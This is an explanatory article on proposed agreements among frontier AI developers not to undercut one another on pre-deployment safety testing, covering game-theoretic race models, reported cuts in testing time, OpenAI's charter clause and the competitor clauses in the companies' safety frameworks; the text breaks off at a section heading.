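# Agreements among AI developers not to undercut one another on safety testing

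## What is a non-undercutting agreement, and why would rivals want one?

A non-undercutting agreement is a mutual commitment by rival AI developers not to gain a competitive advantage by doing less safety testing than the others, or by spending less time on it. The rivals are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Before releasing a model, a frontier developer checks it for dangerous abilities and unsafe behavior, which is called pre-deployment testing.

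GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows what testing can find. Over six months, a "red team" of outside experts tried to break the model. One of them, the chemist Andrew White, told the Financial Times (2023) that he had used it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. With access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, the model also found a place to make the compound. The findings let OpenAI block such answers before it released the model more widely. Such testing costs money and takes up experts' time, but for a company in a race the delay is usually a bigger drawback, since the company earns nothing from a finished model while the tests run and a competitor's may already be on sale.

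Developers that joined the agreement could still compete over price, features, research and staff, but would give up trying to get ahead by doing less safety testing than their rivals.

### The forms a commitment can take

How tightly a commitment binds a company depends mostly on who can hold the company to it. A unilateral promise is among the weakest commitments. A company announces that it will test every model to a certain depth before release, but only its reputation backs the promise, and it can rewrite the policy when keeping it becomes inconvenient. A third-party review in July 2026 found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

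A company is somewhat more likely to keep a promise that is conditional on its rivals doing the same, because it doesn't have to fear being the only one to keep it. But each company may wait for the others to act first. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a different kind of conditional promise, to stop competing with a safety-minded project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, adding that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

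Companies can avoid waiting for one another to act by making parallel pledges, in which several companies say much the same thing at about the same time, each speaking for itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour span on September 12, 2026. But companies that make such pledges owe each other nothing, and each may mean something different by its pledge.

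A shared standard addresses the second of these defects. The companies adopt one written procedure, so that "full testing" means the same thing at each one and an outsider can tell when somebody has skipped a step. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists open technical standards for safety evaluations as one form that cooperation between developers could take. Developers could go further by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, on the same terms. They would then make no promises to one another, but each would know that its rivals had agreed to be examined by the same auditor, and the auditor could enforce its own contract with each developer.

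In a binding contract, developers make promises directly to each other, and a company that keeps its promises can sue one that doesn't. This assumes the contract is lawful, which is in some doubt under US antitrust law. The industry already has a common body, the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees the Forum as suited to high-level principles and some information sharing, and expects binding commitments to come from companies dealing directly with each other.

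An accord brokered by a government is at the strong end of the range, and it may carry penalties and involve other governments. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework of this type, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The ranking is rough, because a contract with a strict auditor may bind a company more tightly than a vague government accord.

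### The collective action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, gives a widely used explanation of why a company that wants to test properly would need its competitors' consent. They do not believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it as a worst case. Even such a company has reasons to make its product safe: customers pay less for dangerous goods, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. These incentives are weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer itself may have trouble measuring it. Many of the possible harms fall on people who never bought the product, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay.

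When companies are racing and coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that cuts back on testing improves its expected ranking at the others' expense, which gives them a reason to cut back too. Once they have all done so, the ranking is about the same as before, but every product is riskier. Askell and her coauthors call this a collective action problem, in which all would do better if all cooperated, yet each believes it is better off defecting.

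A price war has the same structure, but the public gains when companies fail to cooperate on prices. The paper argues that a race to test less is different because outsiders bear part of the harm. It also considers why drug companies, for whom speed matters too, have not raced to the bottom. The explanation it finds most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum standard to a level most people accept. An agreement among AI developers would be a substitute for such a standard, or a stopgap until there is one.

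They then write the choice down in general form. Let *p* be the probability that a company gives to its rival cooperating. The company does best to cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *a* is its payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it alone cooperates, *c* when it alone defects, and *d* when both defect. The five factors that make cooperation easier correspond to the five letters:

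- high trust (a larger *p*)
- shared upside (a larger *a*)
- low exposure, meaning a smaller loss when cooperation goes unreciprocated (a larger *b*)
- low advantage from exploiting a cooperative rival (a smaller *c*)
- shared downside, so that mutual defection is visibly bad for both (a smaller *d*)

Trust also feeds on itself. A company that shows more of it tends to receive more, and the spiral runs downwards just as easily.

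The argument assumes that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In many markets, the second or third entrant has done better by learning from the pioneer's mistakes. Where that holds, a few extra weeks of testing do a company little harm, and an agreement has little to fix. The paper also concedes that real companies' behavior doesn't fit neatly into "cooperate" and "defect", because investment in safety comes in degrees and rivals may be unable to tell whether one of them has fallen short.

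### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Two developers, A and B, each have a model ready and choose between full and short testing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, in arbitrary units.

| | B tests fully | B tests less |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **A tests less** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B tests fully, A gets 8 by doing the same and 10 by testing less. If B tests less, A gets 1 by testing fully and 4 by testing less. So A tests less whatever it expects of B, and since the table is symmetrical, B does too. Both end up with 4 when they could have had 8. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because even if A were certain that B would test fully, it would still prefer 10 to 8. Talking beforehand doesn't change the outcome unless it changes the payoffs. A contract would change them if it set damages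 of more than 2 for undercutting a rival that kept its word, because the 10 would then fall below 8.

Developers release models again and again, however, and repetition can do some of the work of a contract. Suppose each follows a simple rule: test fully until the other tests less, and from then on test less for good. Let *w* be the continuation weight, the value a company puts on the next round relative to the present one. It combines the company's patience with the chance that there will be a comparable next round at all. Keeping to full testing is worth 8 + 8*w* + 8*w*² and so on, which sums to 8/(1 − *w*). Undercutting brings 10 once and 4 in every later round, or 10 + 4*w*/(1 − *w*). Full testing is at least as good when

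8/(1 − *w*) ≥ 10 + 4*w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying through by (1 − *w*) gives 8 ≥ 10 − 6*w*, so *w* must be at least (10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = 1/3. The numerator is what a company gains by cheating once, and the denominator is how far its payoff then falls when it is punished.

One third is a low threshold. A company that cares half as much about the next release as about this one would keep testing if it expected its rival to do the same. Mutual short testing also remains a stable outcome, so repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The arrangement breaks down when a company believes the coming release could decide the race. Suppose a company's patience alone would give a weight of 0.9, but it sees a 70% chance that the coming release will settle who wins. There is then only a 30% chance of a later round in which anyone could punish it, and *w* falls to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, below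 the threshold. The prize for undercutting would presumably grow too. If it rose from 10 to 20, *w* would have to reach (20 − 8)/(20 − 4), or 3/4. Askell and her coauthors think that repeated play generally favors cooperation, except when progress is very rapid, which could turn the contest into something close to a single round.

Slow detection also weakens an agreement. If a company can test less for two releases in a row before its rival notices, the condition becomes *w*² ≥ 1/3, so *w* must be at least about 0.58. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a related result in a fuller model, where two firms continuously choose how fast to advance and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When new capabilities stay hidden inside a company until deployment, a longer lag lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other can respond, which makes restraint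 harder to sustain.

### When only trust is missing

The incentives change if being the only company to test less brings 7 instead of the 10 in the table, perhaps because the company fears that an accident with its own model would wreck the business it has just won. Mutual full testing, at 8, is now the best outcome for each side, and neither wants to undercut a rival that tests fully. But a company still gets only 1 if it tests fully and its rival does not. With these payoffs, the inequality from Askell and her coauthors becomes 8*p* + (1 − *p*) > 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so full testing is the better choice when *p*, the probability that the rival tests fully, is above 3/4. A developer that is 80% sure of its rival tests fully, and one that is 60% sure cuts its tests short, although both would prefer mutual full testing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a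 stag together but may each run off after a hare.

An agreement has to do more in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, credible assurance that rivals will cooperate may be enough, and a public pledge backed by some evidence of good faith could provide it. A prisoner's dilemma requires penalties, or developers who expect to keep dealing with one another for a long time and can monitor each other closely.

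It is hard to tell from what executives say which of the two games describes the AI industry. Axios called the situation in mid-2026 a classic prisoner's dilemma. The answers Hassabis and Amodei gave in January sound more like a stag hunt, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes them as a sign that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause by everyone, because it prefers 8 to 4, and it might then break the pause.

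In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, whether a firm wants to stop depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit from going further. When the risk is low, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, so the firms need to coordinate. In their second model, the rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. If firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. These models concern the pace of development, and their firms count only their own lost profits. Applying them to testing is an extrapolation, but a fairly natural one, since longer testing is one way a company slows down.

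### More rivals, and what they know of each other

The AI industry has more than two developers, so a two-player table is too small to represent it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. When *µ* is high, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does. "Enmity," *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

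When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Reducing safety slightly raises a team's chance by an amount proportional to 1/*µ*, but it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when safety equals *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. Once safety is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level each one chooses.

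The formulas also cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everybody's. For maximum enmity and a *µ* of 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals raises the risk in every row. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks in that setting and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more entrants. In a later race model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), more rivals also raise the risk, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

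In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends entirely on its lead over the second team, so a leader that knows a rival is close takes more risk. (With low enmity and a low *µ*, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but never safer than none.) This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh, for whom hidden capabilities are the problem, but the models differ in how teams can use information. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once, so a leader can only use the information to judge how close its rival is. In the 2026 models, restraint is worthwhile because a firm can see what its rival has done and respond. Even so, in *Racing to Ruin* faster detection can tempt a firm to wait until its rival has stopped first. For an agreement on testing, it would be useful for companies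 to know how thoroughly each one tests, but risky for them to know how near each is to its next release, and it may be hard to share the first without revealing the second.

Armstrong and his coauthors mention agreements as a way for teams to move away from the equilibrium when a race is especially dangerous. They also note that secrecy, which lowers risk in their model, makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

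### Does competition in fact shorten testing?

All of these models assume that pressure from rivals reduces caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption on people. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round they chose between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half steps and more money but adding to their own risk of a setback. Both preregistered hypotheses failed: raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did a player's taste for risk. Exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and that those who had fallen behind did it more than those in front. This pattern fits the theory of undercutting well, but it was found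 only after the planned tests showed no significant effects. The setback in the game also hit only the player who had risked it, whereas an AI disaster would harm others too.

The best-documented case among real companies dates from April 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had days, and people with knowledge of the matter attributed the rush to a wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* put the window at sometimes less than a week and quoted a current tester who called the change reckless. All three accounts rely on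 the Financial Times report, so they do not confirm one another. Testing time is also a crude measure, since a company with better tools may get through more checks in a week than it once did in a month. But Windows Central reported that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, and a test lasting a few days would miss capabilities that take that long to find.

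Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is a less clear-cut case. Its system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model, has a section on the integrity of its evaluations under time pressure. Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it, which the forecaster Peter Wildeford listed among his main concerns. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that outside testers had only days, with new models now arriving every month or two. He added that with proper testing he would probably have been content to see the model released. The time pressure is evident, and it is reasonable to guess that rivals caused it, but a company can also hurry for its customers or its own research plans.

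In December 2025, a rival's influence was clearer, but the effect on testing was less clear. Google had released Gemini 3 in late November, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red." TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it up. The model launched on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that it was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). If TechRadar's sources were right, a competitor's launch brought OpenAI's forward by days or weeks. The lost time could have come out of safety testing or, just as easily, out of polishing the product.

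## What has each company promised to do in response to a rival?

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to winning the race. Later safety policies from OpenAI and other frontier developers cover careless rivals instead, and allow the companies to do less in response. No competitor signed these promises, and each company judges for itself whether a rival's conduct has changed its own obligations.

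### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stretch of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements," and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

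OpenAI did not mention testing in this clause, but a rival that believed the promise would not have to rush its safety checks to stay ahead of OpenAI. In the race model of Armstrong and his coauthors, teams take fewer risks when they mind losing less, and OpenAI was in effect saying that it would not mind much. It would even consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone. However, the promise could also encourage rivals to hurry, because the first careful project to get close to AGI would gain OpenAI's help and lose a competitor.

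The charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious," and OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a project is both. A "project" could be a government program as well as a company. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since former OpenAI employees founded it with safety as a stated purpose, but OpenAI's leaders may be especially slow to endorse its values. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames a deep schism between the two companies for the race toward ever more powerful models. OpenAI also gave no rule for choosing between two careful projects that are equally close to building AGI.

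OpenAI's promise depends on whether a rival "comes close" to building AGI "before we do," but the charter doesn't specify what happens in a close race, when time for testing is likely to be scarcest. Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 55% chance of building AGI within two years. If it gives itself 30%, the promise clearly applies. If it gives itself 60%, the rival has passed the charter's example threshold, but OpenAI still expects to get there first and can argue that it owes nothing. The charter offers that threshold only as an illustration of what a trigger "might be," and it doesn't specify who makes the estimate.

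Even if OpenAI decided to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it, the two companies would still have to negotiate the terms. Assistance could mean staff, computing power, money or the models themselves, and the rival might not want it on OpenAI's terms. To "stop competing" could mean ending the training of new models or withdrawing products that people already pay for. OpenAI left these details to later agreements, which could also face antitrust objections because they would be between direct competitors.

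### Who could hold OpenAI to it?

A promise made to the public usually gives no one the right to sue. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 made its promises slightly easier to enforce. The company moved its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and OpenAI's nonprofit controls the PBC. California's attorney general agreed not to object, on terms set out in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). One term requires the PBC to publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum alone.

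A duty to publish the charter may not include a duty to follow it, so OpenAI could argue that it complies as long as the charter stays on its website. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, interprets the term as requiring the corporation to adopt the charter as its principles. On that reading, the attorney general might have a case if OpenAI openly renounced the clause. It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise, because OpenAI itself interprets the conditions. A rival that had hoped for assistance could not sue under the memorandum, because its terms apply only to the parties.

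Another of the attorney general's terms, which may matter more, requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders. If ceasing to compete with a rival counts as a safety issue, the directors could not refuse merely because investors would lose a lot of money. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly described what it takes "safety and security" to cover. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, expects that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because the mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, does not mention it, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

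The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays twice and that its questions had delayed other models too. But delaying a model is a much smaller step than ceasing to compete, and the memorandum does not assign the committee any decision under the charter clause.

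### Has the condition already been met?

The argument that OpenAI should already be helping a rival starts from OpenAI's own forecasts. Not For Private Gain cites a 2026 interview in which Sam Altman expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system he would call AGI. If AGI is that near, a rival whose models are about as good as OpenAI's probably has a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. If that rival also takes safety seriously, both conditions in OpenAI's charter seem to hold.

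The obvious reply is that Altman was forecasting OpenAI's own success, so he did not expect a rival to get there "before we do." He may also have been using "AGI" more loosely than the charter does, since a system can impress its makers well before it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Anyone who makes the argument also has to persuade OpenAI that the rival is value-aligned.

The replies are right about the wording. But on their reading, the promise applies only once OpenAI concludes that it is behind, and the head of a company that depends on investors has strong reasons not to say so publicly.

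In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined both, Reuters reported at the time, and Altman soon returned. The episode shows that a rival may refuse to join forces, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would apply the charter, because the directors were trying to resolve a leadership crisis. A merger would also have gone further than the clause, which assumes that the two projects remain separate.

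### What changed in April 2026

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, but leaves out the promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-minded competitor.

However, OpenAI had not deleted the clause. The charter was still on its website in August 2026, with the same wording as *OpenAI Charter*, an older copy in the AI governance archive AGORA. Not For Private Gain found the clause in place in September, and in November the footer of OpenAI's *Safety* page still linked to the charter. Removing the charter would be risky for OpenAI because of its agreement with California. An earlier comparison by Not For Private Gain listed the whole charter, including the stop-and-assist commitment, as having survived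 the restructuring.

OpenAI therefore has two statements of principle on its website, and only the older one contains the promise. Altman did not explain how the two statements relate, but he wrote that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change." By that standard, OpenAI owes the public an explanation if it no longer means to keep the 2018 promise. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment in its first annual report on its mission and to describe what it has done to prepare to carry it out.

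In the new principles, OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work." This is the closest equivalent to the old clause. It is broader than the charter in one respect, because it does not depend on a rival being ahead, and it comes closer to a joint pause for testing. But it is only a prediction, and OpenAI does not specify a trigger or promise to stop competing or help anyone.

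Altman's other principles also fit poorly with the charter clause, which would have OpenAI help another project build AGI first. He wants AGI in the hands of as many people as possible and promises to resist the concentration of power. In a blog post quoted by Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wanted "no one to have the ring." However, the charter also commits OpenAI to avoiding undue concentrations of power.

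### When the rival is careless

OpenAI's current promises about careless rivals are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe enough to develop and release. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

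In a section on "marginal risk," OpenAI considers what it would do if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If it could "rigorously confirm" that this had happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area." It attached three conditions:

- The adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm."
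- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment.
- Its safeguards must stay "at a level more protective than the other AI developer," and it must share information to back up that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." The three conditions are real limits, which a company seeking complete discretion would not have written. But rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments," meaning what other companies have already released. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to that judgment, so a rival with weaker safeguards could influence it without any public acknowledgment.

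Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical systems, but OpenAI would still need some safeguards, and it had not yet specified any for those systems that it could relax. Its rule was to halt further development until it had. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 text was still the latest version when Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September, but the rewrite may change or remove the rival clause.

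OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain describes the newer document as narrower and weaker, but it is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties in California if the company breaks it.

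In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Its reason, quoted from the new policy in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

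People disagree about whether this was a break with the past. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued over whether the older commitments already had "escape clauses." One quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said that a company would delay a model "if needed" until its safeguards were ready. The commenter conceded that the passage did not explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but argued that it would be odd to read into it an unstated exception for when other companies were not delaying.

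Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, both have an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors." When version 3.0 came out, Time reported that Anthropic had promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. The promise to delay would therefore no longer apply if another company drew level, even if the danger were just as great.

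This promise nearly complements OpenAI's charter clause. OpenAI would stop competing if it fell behind a careful rival, and Anthropic would slow down if it were ahead. But each company judges for itself whether it is ahead or behind, and neither has to act if they are nearly tied. The texts also change quickly. Anthropic lists version 3.3 of its policy as taking effect on May 26, 2026, six weeks before version 3.4, and it made further commitments in September, when the developers proposed to slow down together. A competitor that planned its own testing around Anthropic's policy would have to keep checking which version was in force.

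Google DeepMind's position is less definite. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in version 3.1 since April 2026, is the company's policy for severe risks from its most capable models. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company acknowledges in the policy that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. A thief who cannot steal a model from a well-defended company can try to steal a similar one elsewhere. The acknowledgment concerns the limits of acting alone and doesn't give the company permission to lower its safeguards when a rival does.

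But rivals can affect which risks Google DeepMind accepts. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies that indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a risk assessment that includes explicitly deciding whether a risk is acceptable. An assessor who counts only the risk that a new model adds to what rivals have already released will accept more models than one who counts all the harm the model could do.

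### How two clauses can lower both companies' safeguards

Suppose two companies, A and B, both have safeguards that score 80 on an invented scale from 0 to 100. Each has a clause modeled on OpenAI's that lets it lower its safeguards if its rival's are weaker, provided that it stays 5 points above the rival. As long as both companies measure correctly, neither may lower its safeguards.

Now suppose that A underestimates B's safeguards by 15 points, perhaps because it can test B's model from outside but cannot see how B monitors its users. A believes that B is at 65 and lowers its own safeguards to 70. B makes no mistakes. It correctly sees A at 70 and lowers its own to 75. If A keeps making the same error, the next round looks like this:

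| | A's safeguards | B's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 |
| A takes B to be at 65 | 70 | 80 |
| B responds | 70 | 75 |
| A takes B to be at 60 | 65 | 75 |
| B responds | 65 | 70 |

Each company believes throughout that it is the more protective one. If *e* is A's error and *m* is the margin each has to keep, A moves to B's level minus *e* plus *m*, and B then moves to A's new level plus *m*. After a full round, B is *e* − 2*m* lower, which is 5 points here, and A falls by the same amount in the next round. Both levels keep falling as long as the error is more than twice the margin. With a margin of 10 points instead of 5, A would still drop once, from 80 to 75, but B would have no grounds to lower its own level.

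OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. GovAI doubts that companies can meet such a requirement, because they would have to assess the rival's model and verify that its safeguards are weaker, and they may lack the information to do either. OpenAI's duty to announce the change would also help, since B could reply that A was mistaken. But B might instead use the announcement to justify lowering its own safeguards. In the previous section's payoff example, a company gained by being the only one to test less. Under these clauses, a company can do the same while believing that its rival did so first.

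If there is a third company, safeguards can slide even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose company C releases an equally capable model with safeguards at 40. A and B can then both drop to 45 and still keep to their margins. Each may reason that its own model adds little to the total risk because C's is already available. That may be true of either company alone, but a would-be attacker now has three weakly protected models to try instead of one. If C later improves its safeguards, A and B would have to raise theirs again to stay ahead, but some of the harm may already have been done.

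### Why the companies want such clauses

According to GovAI, Anthropic and OpenAI justify comparing themselves with rivals by arguing that stricter safeguards sometimes would not meaningfully reduce the total risk. OpenAI argues that a rival's release can limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards achieve. If anybody can get dangerous instructions from a competitor's model, a refusal by OpenAI's model may do little except inconvenience honest users, such as biologists with a legitimate question.

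This argument is reasonable when the rival's model is about as capable, is as easy to get and will stay available. It is weaker when any of these conditions fails. A more capable model can do more harm behind the same safeguards, and a company with many more users puts the danger within reach of more people. The rival might also withdraw its model or repair its safeguards soon afterwards.

Anthropic justifies giving up its unilateral pause by arguing that a responsible developer that paused alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, while less responsible companies would take the lead. That could well be true, but every developer that considers itself more responsible than the rest, as most presumably do, can make the same argument. If all of them act on it, none slows down. This collective action problem is as much a reason to seek an agreement as to refuse to pause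 alone.

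## What have developers already agreed together, and does any of it protect testing time?

Before the pacing proposals of September 2026, frontier developers had made two sets of joint promises to governments, set up an industry body and agreed to share some safety information. Two developers had also tested each other's models. A company could have kept all of these commitments and still released a model after less testing than its rivals.

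### Promises to governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first was to have people inside and outside each company red-team its models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The signatories didn't specify how long the red-teaming should last or what result should delay a release.

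The July text also covered only models more powerful than anything already on the market. It therefore didn't require a company that was catching up to red-team a model about as good as the leader's. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests that such companies may be the most tempted to cut their tests short. In September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best, so it applied to companies that were catching up as well.

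Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done to keep their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers each independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

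The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten ranged from IBM at 53% to Apple at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this, but only 17% fits the individual scores.) A zero meant the researchers had found no public proof, so a company could score zero on a promise it had kept. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments.

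Three of the indicators measure whether a company did red-teaming internally, whether it brought in outsiders to do it, and whether the exercises covered all the risks the commitments name. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for coverage. None of the 30 indicators measures how long a company tested. OpenAI ranked first on evidence up to December 2024. The cut in its testing time reported in April 2025 would not have lowered its score, provided it still did some red-teaming of each kind.

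Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they were kept, and that companies report what they have done. The advice is still relevant because the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary too.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model that it couldn't keep below that level. The White House commitments had no rule for holding a model back. But each company in Seoul chose its own threshold and tests, so one could decide within a week that its model was safe enough while another spent three months on the same question. A signatory could also rewrite its framework without the others' consent, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise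 to pause.

### The Frontier Model Forum

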